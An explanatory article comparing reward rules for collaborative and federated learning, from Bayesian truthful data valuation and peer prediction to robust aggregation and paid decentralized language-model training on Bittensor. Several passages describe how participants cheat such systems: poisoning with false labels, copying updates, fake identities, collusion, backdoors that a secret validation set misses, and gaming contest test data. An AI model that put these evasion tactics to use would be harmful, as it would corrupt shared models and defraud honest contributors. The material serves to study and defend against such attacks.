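To give parties a reason to submit real data in the first place, the mediator needs to compare the data with something the parties can't see. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, Sim and colleagues use a secret validation set. Their method requires a Bayesian model, which starts with a probability for every possible setting of its parameters (the prior) and updates these probabilities as it receives data. If $T^*$ is the validation set and $D_C$ the combined data of group $C$, the group's utility is

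$$v(D_C)=\log p(T^*\mid D_C)-\log p(T^*)$$

The utility is positive if the model gives the validation set a higher probability after seeing the group's data than before seeing any data. Unlike accuracy, which depends only on the model's most likely answer, the utility also depends on how confident the model is.

For example, suppose the model estimates what share of patients have a disease and initially considers every share equally likely. A hospital has two records, both of sick patients, and the validation set is one other patient. Given its two records, the hospital believes that this patient is sick with a probability of 75%. It can submit its records as they are, withhold one, or submit three copies of each:

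| Submission | Model's probability of "sick" | Value if sick | Value if healthy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both records | 75% | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0.13 |
| One record | 67% | 0.29 | −0.41 | 0.11 |
| Three copies of each | 87.5% | 0.56 | −1.39 | 0.07 |

Copies make the model overconfident, which raises the reward if the patient is sick but lowers it by more if the patient is healthy. If the hospital knew the patient was sick, it would submit the copies and receive 0.56 instead of 0.41. The validation set therefore has to stay secret.

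The same reasoning applies to any false dataset. If $\bar D_i$ is party $i$'s real dataset and $D_i$ a false one, the party expects to lose

$$\sum_T p(T\mid\bar D_i)\,\log\frac{p(T\mid\bar D_i)}{p(T\mid D_i)}\;\ge\;0$$

where the sum runs over all possible validation sets. This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if both datasets lead to the same predictions for the validation set.

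### Why honesty is an equilibrium

*Truthful Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (2024) proposed an earlier rule that rewards each party for how well its own data predict a validation set. This rule rewards honesty but ignores overlap between parties. Sim and colleagues give an example in which one party has 400 records, a second has 300 different ones, and a third has 250 that all duplicate records of the first. Valued alone, the third party's data are worth slightly more than the second's, 0.135 against 0.131. Shapley values reverse the order, giving the third party 0.042 and the second 0.049.

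Sim and colleagues therefore calculate semivalues from the new utility. Their proof that honesty still pays relies on three assumptions:

- A1: The parties agree on the model, its prior, and how the validation set and each party's data relate to its parameters. These relationships can differ, so a hospital with less precise instruments can declare this in advance.
- A2: The validation set really comes from the distribution that the parties agreed on.
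- A3: Each party believes that the other parties' submissions also come from their agreed distributions, as they would if everyone were honest.

A party's data affect a group's utility with the party, but not the group's utility without it. Under A1 to A3, the utility with the party is highest in expectation when the party submits its real data, whatever group it joins. Because a semivalue's weights are never negative, the party's semivalue is also highest in expectation when it is honest.

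Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by being the only one to change strategy. There may be other equilibria in which several parties lie. Sim and colleagues argue that all parties will prefer the honest one, because the Shapley values add up to $v(D_N)$, whose expected value is highest when everyone is honest. This argument is incomplete, since a larger total can still leave one party with less. But honesty is the easiest strategy for parties to settle on without consulting each other.

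Sim and colleagues also prove that a dishonest party expects its own semivalue to fall by at least as much as any rival's. So a party that cares about its rank can't expect to overtake a rival by spoiling its own data.

### Five ways to cheat

Sim and colleagues tested the rule on artificial regression data, heart disease records, power plant measurements and images of blood cells. One party either submitted its real data or tried one of five dishonest strategies. In the main tests with three parties, that party earned its highest average Shapley value when it was honest on every dataset except the blood cells. The table shows the same party's average Shapley value in two tests with more parties.

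| Strategy | Regression data, 20 parties | Blood cells, 6 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.0161 | 1.160 |
| Only half of the data | 0.0110 | 1.116 |
| Wrong outcomes or labels | 0.0114 | 1.122 |
| Three copies of the data | 0.0161 | 1.167 |
| Extra artificial records with false labels | −0.0058 | 1.140 |
| Noise in the inputs | 0.0062 | 1.153 |

On the blood cell data, copying brought a slightly higher reward than honesty. Sim and colleagues attribute this to a very uncertain prior, which meant that the copies made the model more confident when more confidence was justified. With 20 parties, copying and honesty brought the same average reward, but the rewards for copying varied more.

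The size of the penalties matters too. A party that submitted only half of its data lost 32% of its value in the regression test, but less than 4% in the blood cell test. A hospital might accept a 4% loss to keep half of its patient records private.

### When the assumptions fail

A2 fails if the validation set contains too many errors. In the example of the hospital with two sick patients, suppose a quarter of the validation labels are wrong. The validation patient is then labelled "sick" with a probability of only 62.5%. The hospital's expected value is about −0.01 if it submits both records and 0.03 if it withholds one. Withholding a record makes the model less confident, which is an advantage when the validation labels are unreliable.

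Sim and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments. When they added a little noise to the validation outcomes, the party still earned the highest reward by being honest. With more noise, it earned more by withholding half of its data or adding noise to its own outcomes. They suggest that the mediator remove outliers from the validation set, but this could also remove correct records of unusual patients.

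A3 fails when another party is dishonest. Honesty usually remained the best strategy in these tests, but when a second party had set 10% of its regression outcomes to zero, an otherwise honest party could gain by submitting copies of its data to outweigh the false outcomes. A poisoner can therefore weaken other parties' reasons for honesty as well as damage the model.

The mediator can reduce this influence by giving more weight to small groups. If all the weight is on the empty group, each party gets the value of its own data alone and does best by being honest, whatever the others submit. But like the 2024 rule, the reward then doesn't account for overlap.

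To stay within a limited budget, the mediator can divide all semivalues by a number fixed in advance without affecting the incentive. But the model rewards that Sim and colleagues proposed in 2020 divide each Shapley value by the largest one, which depends on what the parties submit, so the proof does not apply to them. A cap on rewards preserves only a weak incentive. In a test with a cap of 0.06, honesty and copying both earned 0.06.

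The proofs also apply only when the models are Bayesian and a mediator can evaluate every group's data. Sim and colleagues leave federated learning to future work, whereas Truth-Shapley was designed for it.

### Validation data from the other parties

If the mediator has no validation set, it can take one from the parties. In a second version of the rule, it splits each party's submission at random into a training part and a validation part. It then calculates every party's semivalue once for each validation part, $T_1$ to $T_n$. Party $i$'s reward is the sum of the results on the other parties' validation parts:

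$$r_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\phi_i^{(T_j)}$$

Leaving out $T_i$ is essential because a party that helped set its own test could submit records that predict each other well. For example, if it had two measurements, it could replace both with their average, so that whichever one the mediator used for training would predict the other perfectly.

Each party is tested on the others' data but not on its own, so the rule satisfies only a weaker form of symmetry, and two parties that contribute equally to every group may get different rewards. False data can also lower other parties' rewards. When one party added artificial records with false labels, the others' rewards fell because the mediator tested them on some of those records. When the mediator used its own validation set instead, a party that submitted false outcomes or only half of its data raised the others' Shapley values, because the others' data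 became more important.

In the main tests, parties earned the highest rewards by being honest when the mediator set aside a quarter of each dataset for validation. When it set aside half, they earned more by copying on the regression data. Sim and colleagues suggest that copying made up for the half not used for training, and they recommend keeping the validation sets small.

### Peer prediction

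Peer prediction also rewards a party for how well its report fits the other parties' reports, but doesn't measure marginal contributions. Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, apply it to a buyer with a fixed budget and no test data. If $D_{-i}$ stands for all the other parties' data, party $i$'s score is

$$s_i=\log\int\frac{p(\theta\mid D_i)\,p(\theta\mid D_{-i})}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

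where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The score is high when both sets of data point to the same parameters. If the others are honest, a party can't expect to raise its score by changing its data, because changes can only weaken the real connection between its data and theirs. The buyer rescales the scores so that no payment is negative and the total stays within the budget.

Chen and colleagues point out that a fixed payment would also meet their definition of truthfulness, because lying would not pay more than honesty. They therefore look for conditions under which a party loses money if its data lead to a wrong estimate. When $\theta$ has a finite number $m$ of possible values and each produces a different distribution of data, it is enough for the other parties to hold at least $m - 1$ records in total. This condition is usually easy to meet.

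The method assumes that the parties' data are related only through $\theta$. If two hospitals use scanners with the same fault, the fault will make their data agree and raise their scores.

A party with better data also does not necessarily earn more. With only two parties, both get the same score, no matter who has more records. Sim and colleagues compared this with their own rule, using a secret validation set and parties with 400 and 300 records. Their rule gave the larger party 0.098 and the smaller one 0.066.

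### Competitors who gain from each other's mistakes

The rules so far assume that a party cares about its reward, but competitors may also gain when the others get a worse model. Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues (2023) study this situation in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*. Their solution, as Sim and colleagues describe it, penalizes any party whose reported model parameters disagree with those of its peers. It applies to estimating an average and to training a model in repeated small steps.

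Without a penalty, a company can profit by adding error to its report. Suppose $n$ companies each estimate the same quantity, and a mediator averages their reports. One company adds a random error $b$ to its report. It can subtract $b/n$ from the result, so its own estimate doesn't suffer, but its rivals' squared error rises by $b^2/n^2$ on average. If the company gains $\lambda$ for each unit of this increase, its average profit is $\lambda b^2/n^2$, which grows without limit as $b$ grows.

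Now suppose each company pays $c$ times the squared distance between its report and the average of the others' reports. The error $b$ raises the expected charge by $cb^2$, so a company does best by reporting honestly if $c$ is greater than $\lambda/n^2$. With five companies and $\lambda=1$, $c$ must be greater than 0.04.

The mediator needs to know how much a company could gain from its rivals' errors. The penalty also falls on an honest party whose data are unusual. A children's hospital whose true average differs from the others' by $z$ would expect to pay an extra $cz^2$. The penalty measures agreement rather than contribution, so it doesn't replace a rule for sharing the reward.

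| Rule | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-Shapley | Parties that trained the joint model on their best data | Equal value for equally useful blocks of different owners |
| Secret validation set | An agreed Bayesian model and accurate, secret validation data | A strict incentive when a cap limits the reward |
| Other parties' data for validation | An agreed Bayesian model and honest peers | Full symmetry between parties |
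| Peer prediction | Honest peers whose data are related only through the model's parameters | Higher pay for better data |
| Penalty for disagreement | Similar parties and a limit on what they gain from rivals' errors | Rewards that match contributions |

### What a malicious party can still do

These rules make damaging the model more expensive for a party, sometimes only slightly, but they don't limit the damage it can do. In the blood cell test, adding artificial records with false labels lowered the dishonest party's value by 1.7%. If the mediator paid a million euros for each unit of value, the party would lose about 20,000 euros. A company that expected to win 200,000 euros of business from its rivals' mistakes would still cheat. To deter it, the mediator would have to pay ten times as much per unit, raising the total for the six parties from 7 million to 70 million euros.

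A party that plants a backdoor may lose no reward even when the validation set is secret, because predictions on that set can stay the same if the trigger never occurs in it.

A mediator that never charges anyone attracts honest parties, but it also lets a party with no data profit by inventing some. In the example with one validation patient, suppose such a party invents a record of a sick patient. It gains 0.29 if the validation patient is sick and loses 0.41 otherwise. The two outcomes are equally likely, so it expects to lose 0.06. If the mediator replaces negative payments with zero, it expects to gain 0.14. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own rule and say that it gets worse if the attacker can open several accounts.

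Colluding parties can defeat peer prediction because the rule scores them using only their reports. If two hospitals each submit two real records of sick patients, their score is 0.59 in the simple disease model. If they agree to invent ten such records each, it rises to 1.75. The version of Sim and colleagues' rule that takes validation data from the parties has a similar weakness, since two colluders could submit records that predict each other's validation parts. The mediator can prevent this by using its own secret validation set, provided that it does not collude. But a secret set does not stop parties from sharing real data before they join, which can raise their combined Shapley value.

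A party that joins under several identities is still a problem even if every record is real. Sim and colleagues suggest checking business registrations, but a company with two registered subsidiaries would pass that check under both names.

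## Using robust training and fair rewards together

Truthful reward rules don't limit the damage to the model, so a mediator that pays for contributions also needs robust training. The mediator can filter out bad updates before it pays anyone, use one trust score for both training and payment, or value everyone first and then drop the low scorers.

### Three arrangements

A mediator can drop suspicious updates, combine the rest and divide the reward among the parties that sent them. This requires a filter that accepts or rejects each party's update as a whole. The coordinate-wise median doesn't identify which parties to reward, because it can take each parameter from a different party. Krum selects exactly one party's update, so that party would receive the entire reward for the round even if several others had sent almost the same update.

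A single trust score can determine both a party's weight in the joint model and its reward. Xu and Lyu proposed an early version in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*. Their mediator builds a reputation for each party by comparing the directions of updates, so it needs no validation data. It removes parties whose reputation falls too low and gives better models to those with better reputations. Errors in the score are harmful because a party that inflates its score gains influence over the model as well as a larger reward.

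When a mediator values contributions first, it calculates a score for every party, drops the parties with low scores and trains on the remaining data. It therefore relies on scores calculated before it has removed any data that could distort them.

Che and colleagues tested a filter and a contribution score separately and together. Ten parties trained an image classifier, and two of them labelled dogs as cats. The filter first rejects updates that point away from the average, then rejects parties whose changes to the network's last layer look unusual. The contribution score approximates a Shapley value, using each party's last-layer gradient multiplied by its training loss. False labels should conflict with what the joint model has learned, so an attacker's loss should stay high after everyone else's has fallen. The figures are averages over the last 30 of 50 rounds.

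| Defence | Dogs mistaken for cats | Dogs recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 19.5% | 60.5% |
| Filter only | 33.1% | 35.8% | 61.3% |
| Contribution score only | 67.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% |
| Filter and contribution score | 18.8% | 49.9% | 60.5% |

Che and colleagues found that the contribution score alone did worse than no defence, because attackers earned high scores early in training, which gave their later updates more weight. In the combined system, called Secure-CHG, the filter kept them from building up those scores. Once training slows down, the mediator switches the filter off and relies on the contribution score, because honest and dishonest updates are by then too small and similar for the filter to separate.

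The choice of filter also matters. When Che and colleagues replaced their own filter with Krum, they got a similar result on the animal pictures, 20.8%. On pictures of industrial surface defects, 53.9% of attacks succeeded against the combination with Krum, compared with 40.8% without any defence and 24.9% with Secure-CHG. On medical images, the attack rarely worked even without a defence, and Secure-CHG only reduced its success rate from 9.5% to 8.9%.

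Secure-CHG also keeps a long-term reputation for each party, updated each round to 90% of the old reputation plus 10% of the current score. This protects an honest party from one bad round, but it also lets an attacker build up a reputation by behaving well and then contribute nothing. Seven rounds later, the attacker still has 48% of that reputation.

These tests measured the model, not the payments, so they don't show whether the scores would be a fair basis for rewards. They may not be, because each party reports its own loss and the mediator has no data to check it. The filter also keeps only parties that score above the lowest quarter. In a group of ten, it drops at least three in every early round, even if all ten are honest, and those parties would go unpaid if only the remaining ones shared the reward.

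### The fifth hospital

Suppose five hospitals train a model with one parameter, which starts at 0. Four of them send an update of 1.0. The fifth sends 5.0 because it treats patients with a rare form of the disease, and its update is honest. The median is 1.0, as it would be if the fifth hospital were an attacker. A filter that rejects outliers would leave the fifth hospital with no reward. If the mediator instead rewards agreement, for example in proportion to $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance of a hospital's update from the median, the fifth hospital gets 4.8% of the total reward and each of the others gets 23.8%.

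The fifth hospital's data may still be the most valuable. Suppose that one in five future patients has the rare form, that the best parameter is 5 for these patients and 1 for everyone else, and that utility is the reduction in average squared error compared with the starting model. Averaging the four ordinary updates gives a utility of 2.6, and adding the fifth raises it to 3.24. The fifth hospital's leave-one-out value is therefore 0.64, while each of the others has a value of only 0.04 because the other three ordinary hospitals can replace it.

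This depends on the validation set and on the way the mediator measures contributions:

| How the mediator measures the contribution | The fifth hospital's value |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, averaging, one in five validation patients rare | 0.64 |
| Leave-one-out, averaging, no rare validation patients | −0.64 |
| Leave-one-out, median, either validation set | 0 |
| Shapley, averaging, one in five validation patients rare | −1.24 |

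The Shapley value is negative because it includes the case in which the fifth hospital joins first. A model with a parameter of 5 is so bad for ordinary patients that this case outweighs the improvement the hospital brings to the full group. So a mediator that values the hospitals first and then drops those with low scores could expel the fifth hospital even if the validation set is representative.

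A validation set that includes rare patients would at least let the mediator see the benefit. But if only the fifth hospital treats such patients, it would have to supply the records for its own test and could choose ones that favor it.

Hayes and Ohrimenko's defence has the same cost, since it can remove what only one hospital's data contain.

### Honest parties that reputation systems exclude

Tests on medical images suggest that this problem is common. In *PoCQ*, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) simulated 20 parties with dissimilar data, four of them malicious, training a model to classify images of colon tissue. Their system has no central mediator. Four to six other parties compare each update's size and direction with those of the other updates they have received, then vote on whether to accept it. A party's reputation determines how much its vote and its update count.

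They compared this system with two earlier ones, VBFL and LBFL, in which parties judge each other's updates by accuracy on their own data. The table combines five runs, each with a different attack.

| System | Attackers excluded at some point | Honest parties excluded at some point |
|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| VBFL | 12 of 20 | 25 of 80 |
| LBFL | 12 of 20 | 42 of 80 |

More than two thirds of the parties that VBFL and LBFL excluded were honest, even though Abed and colleagues ran both systems on the most lenient settings at which they could still learn from such data. If excluded parties also lost their reward, these systems would mostly punish honest parties.

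Excluding honest parties also harms the model. Without any attack, LBFL rejected 81% of honest updates, and its model reached 71.0% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for plain averaging. Krum reached only 45.5%, because no single party had representative data. When all parties had similar data, Krum reached 69.5% and averaging reached 78.8%.

One of the attacks shows how badly agreement can work as a basis for payment. The attackers saw all the honest updates and sent updates close to their average, shifted slightly in a harmful direction. The cosine similarity between an update and the typical direction averaged 0.69 for the attackers and 0.23 for honest parties. A mediator that paid in proportion to this similarity would have given an attacker three times as much as an honest party. PoCQ rejected none of the attackers' updates, but with four attackers among 20 parties, those updates hardly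 lowered the model's accuracy.

PoCQ treats unusual parties more gently than the older systems. It permanently removes a party only for misconduct that its public records prove, such as copying another party's update. If a party's updates merely look odd, PoCQ suspends it for 5 rounds, then for 10, 20 and 40 rounds if the problem recurs. A hospital like the fifth one would still do badly. PoCQ rejects an update if at least two of the network's four layers change by more than 2.5 times the typical amount, and the fifth hospital's update is five times the typical size. If this happened in every round, three rejections after the five-round warm-up would lower the hospital's reputation from 0.5 to 0.09, below the limit of 0.1. PoCQ would then suspend it for a total of 35 of the 50 rounds.

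PoCQ's reputation is also a poor measure of contribution. It rises by the same rule whenever the other parties accept an update, however useful the update was. The reputations of a hospital with barely useful data and the group's best contributor would both approach the maximum of 1, so rewards based on reputation would be nearly the same for both.

### How the aggregation rule changes the scores

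Adopting a robust aggregation rule may also change what each party earns. Pejo and colleagues trained an image classifier with five parties under several rules. They scored the parties with GTG-Shapley and with a direction score, which compares each party's update with the combined one, and scaled each method's five scores to add up to 1.

Pejo and colleagues compared federated averaging with FedProx and FedNova, two rules designed for parties that hold very different amounts and kinds of data. FedProx discourages each party's model from straying far from the joint one, and FedNova corrects for differences in how long the parties train. When all the parties were honest and their data differed in this way, the direction scores changed by no more than 0.001 between rules. The GTG-Shapley scores changed by up to 0.028, about as much as they varied between repeated runs. The distortion was small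 in this test, although Pejo and colleagues call it substantial.

They tested Krum and Zeno only with an attacker or with wrong labels, so the effect of these rules on a group with clean data is unknown. The test with wrong labels is still relevant to honest groups, because careless parties also mislabel records. All five parties had similar images, but an increasing share of their labels was random. These are the direction scores:

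| Rule | No random labels | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| Zeno | 0.211 | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.190 | 0.170 |
| Krum | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.219 | 0.212 |

Under Krum, the two parties with the worst labels had the highest scores. If the parties shared 100,000 euros in proportion to these scores, the party with clean labels would lose 2,700 euros after a switch from averaging to Krum, and the party with 75% random labels would gain 2,600. Under Krum, the direction score measures how similar each party is to the one Krum picked. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum picked badly because nearly every party had wrong labels.

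Robust rules can also hide an attacker from a score based on marginal contributions. When one party flipped its labels, its GTG-Shapley score was 0.192 under averaging and 0.210 under Zeno, the highest of the five. The scores varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between runs, so this ranking may be due to chance, but Pejo and colleagues give a plausible explanation for it. Zeno removes most of the harm from every group that includes the attacker, so those groups look about as good as the groups without the attacker. The direction score did better here, giving the attacker the lowest score under all three rules.

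A mediator could avoid this by using the robust rule for the joint model and plain averaging for the scores. The harm would then show up in the scores, but the scores would measure contributions to a model that nobody uses. For example, the fifth hospital would receive a leave-one-out value of 0.64 for improving the average, even though the joint model uses the median.

### What encrypted aggregation hides

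Secure aggregation shows the mediator only the sum of the updates, not the individual ones that filters and most contribution scores need. Working from sums alone doesn't solve the problem. To calculate a leave-one-out value from the updates, the mediator needs the sum of all updates and the sum without party $i$. The difference between them is party $i$'s update:

$$\sum_{j} u_j-\sum_{j\ne i}u_j=u_i$$

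A mediator that sees both sums can therefore recover exactly what the encryption was supposed to hide. Computing the Shapley value requires these sums and many more.

One way round this is to infer contributions from how the joint model changes when different parties take part. Pejo and Biczok showed in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2023) that a mediator can estimate how good each party's data are even when it sees only combined updates. For example, suppose two of three hospitals, A, B and C, take part in each round. Accuracy rises by 2.0 points with A and B, by 1.2 with A and C, and by 1.6 with B and C. If the hospitals' effects simply add up, A accounts for 0.8 points, B for 1.2 and C for 0.4. In practice the effects overlap and shrink as the model improves, so the mediator needs many rounds to get even a rough ranking. The method also leaks private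 information, since a company may not want anyone to know that its data are poor.

PoCQ gives up some privacy instead. For each update to a model with about 1.66 million parameters, a party publishes only four numbers, the size of the change in each layer. Anyone can use these to check whether the voters judged the update's size correctly. But the four to six parties that vote on an update receive all of it. In a group of 20, a company would show each update to between a fifth and a third of the other members. Drug companies that chose MELLODDY to protect trade secrets would probably refuse to share this much.

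Hayes and Ohrimenko assumed secure hardware. Such hardware could run the filter and the scoring privately and release only the model and the payments, but the parties would have to trust it, and each payment would still reveal something about the data behind it. Che and colleagues suggest cryptographic alternatives for future versions of their system. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a party prove that its contribution meets some condition without showing the data, and secure multi-party computation could let several parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's inputs. Like secure hardware, these methods don't stop a party from supplying false records.

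### Open networks that pay strangers

Some networks already combine filtering with payment in real money, and let anyone join without revealing who they are. The best-documented ones run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Gauntlet, a mechanism they built to train language models this way. Participants mainly contribute computing power, and a validator, which acts as the mediator, assigns each of them a portion of public text to train on.

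Gauntlet uses a single score for both purposes. In each round, the validator picks a few participants at random and scores each one's update by how much it lowers the loss on a small sample of text, much as Zeno does. These scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator uses only their ranking, which it feeds into a rating system designed for multiplayer games.

Updates are visible to everyone, so a participant could copy someone else's instead of training. To detect this, the validator also tests each update on the text it assigned to that participant. Real training should help more on the assigned text than on random text, while a copied update should help about equally on both. The validator records which text the update helped more on, keeps a running average of these results, and multiplies the participant's rating by it. Participants also lose a quarter of this average whenever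 they miss a deadline, send data in the wrong format or fall too far behind the joint model.

The final score $s_p$ determines the payment:

$$\text{share}_p=\frac{(s_p-s_{\min})^2}{\sum_k(s_k-s_{\min})^2}$$

Three participants with scores of 3, 2 and 1 would receive 80%, 20% and nothing. Squaring is meant to discourage people from splitting their computers among several identities. If scores rise in proportion to computing power and the lowest score is 0, ten processors entered as one participant earn ten times as much as the same processors entered separately. But squaring doesn't discourage copies, because ten identities submitting the same excellent update would each earn the full amount. The main protection against copies is therefore the comparison with assigned text, which may not be enough, since someone with two identities could train once on both assigned portions and submit the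 result twice, with a little noise to disguise it.

The highest scorers' updates also enter the average, each with equal weight. In the first live run, the validator combined the 15 best updates in each of 20,000 rounds and produced a model with 1.2 billion parameters. On three standard tests, it scored within half a percentage point of a same-sized model that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally. Its loss fell faster in the first half of the run, which they take as a sign that the payments encouraged people to process more text than required. They could not measure how much text the participants used, so the two models may have had quite different amounts of training.

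*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens of text. At least 70 parties took part over the whole run, each expected to have eight or more high-end processors. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, an older model that Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text.

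An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and Gauntlet accepted an average of 16.9. It had room for 20, so a shortage of places probably doesn't explain all the rejections. Lidin and colleagues mention low quality, failed checks and suspected copying, but they don't report how often each occurred, so outsiders can't tell how many of the rejected participants were cheating and how many were honest but slow.

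### What people did to get paid

Lidin and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a participant could disrupt training with a single enormous update before its score had time to fall. According to Learn Bittensor, an educational site, one Christmas Day somebody disrupted the whole network that ran Gauntlet by sending updates with very large values, and the developers needed 48 hours to fix it. Both live runs scaled the updates to limit the influence of any single one. In the larger run, the validator adjusted them relative to the median size.

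Participants on other Bittensor networks found different weaknesses. An earlier network for training language models gave the whole reward to the best model, and according to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), this encouraged participants to hoard their models instead of sharing them. The network's replacement pays everyone in proportion to their work. TAO Daily's *From Exploits to Excellence* reports that some participants on a network called Gradients found the test data and trained on them, while others copied the leading entries. The operators then added artificial test data that participants could not identify in advance, a practical version of the secret validation set, and disqualified anyone who did suspiciously badly on them.

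The company behind Covenant-72B also ran a contest called Crusades. According to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, participants "broke" the first version within a day, and the company had to start over with a new one.

These accounts come from the operators or from sites that follow Bittensor closely, and they give few details. They are good evidence that people will quickly attack a payment rule when money is at stake, but weak evidence of how often attacks succeed, because operators know only about the attacks they noticed.

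The finished models show that strangers can train a competent language model together. A model can turn out well even if some participants collected money for copied work, so these results don't establish that the payments were fair. Ordinary tests would also miss a backdoor. Lidin and colleagues did not report a comparison run without Gauntlet's filter, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

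The results also transfer poorly to hospitals and banks. Gauntlet assumes that everyone trains on similar text, so an unusual update is more likely to be an error or an attack, and nobody is in the position of the fifth hospital. Its main check against copying also requires the validator to hold each participant's training text, which hospitals using federated learning can't allow.
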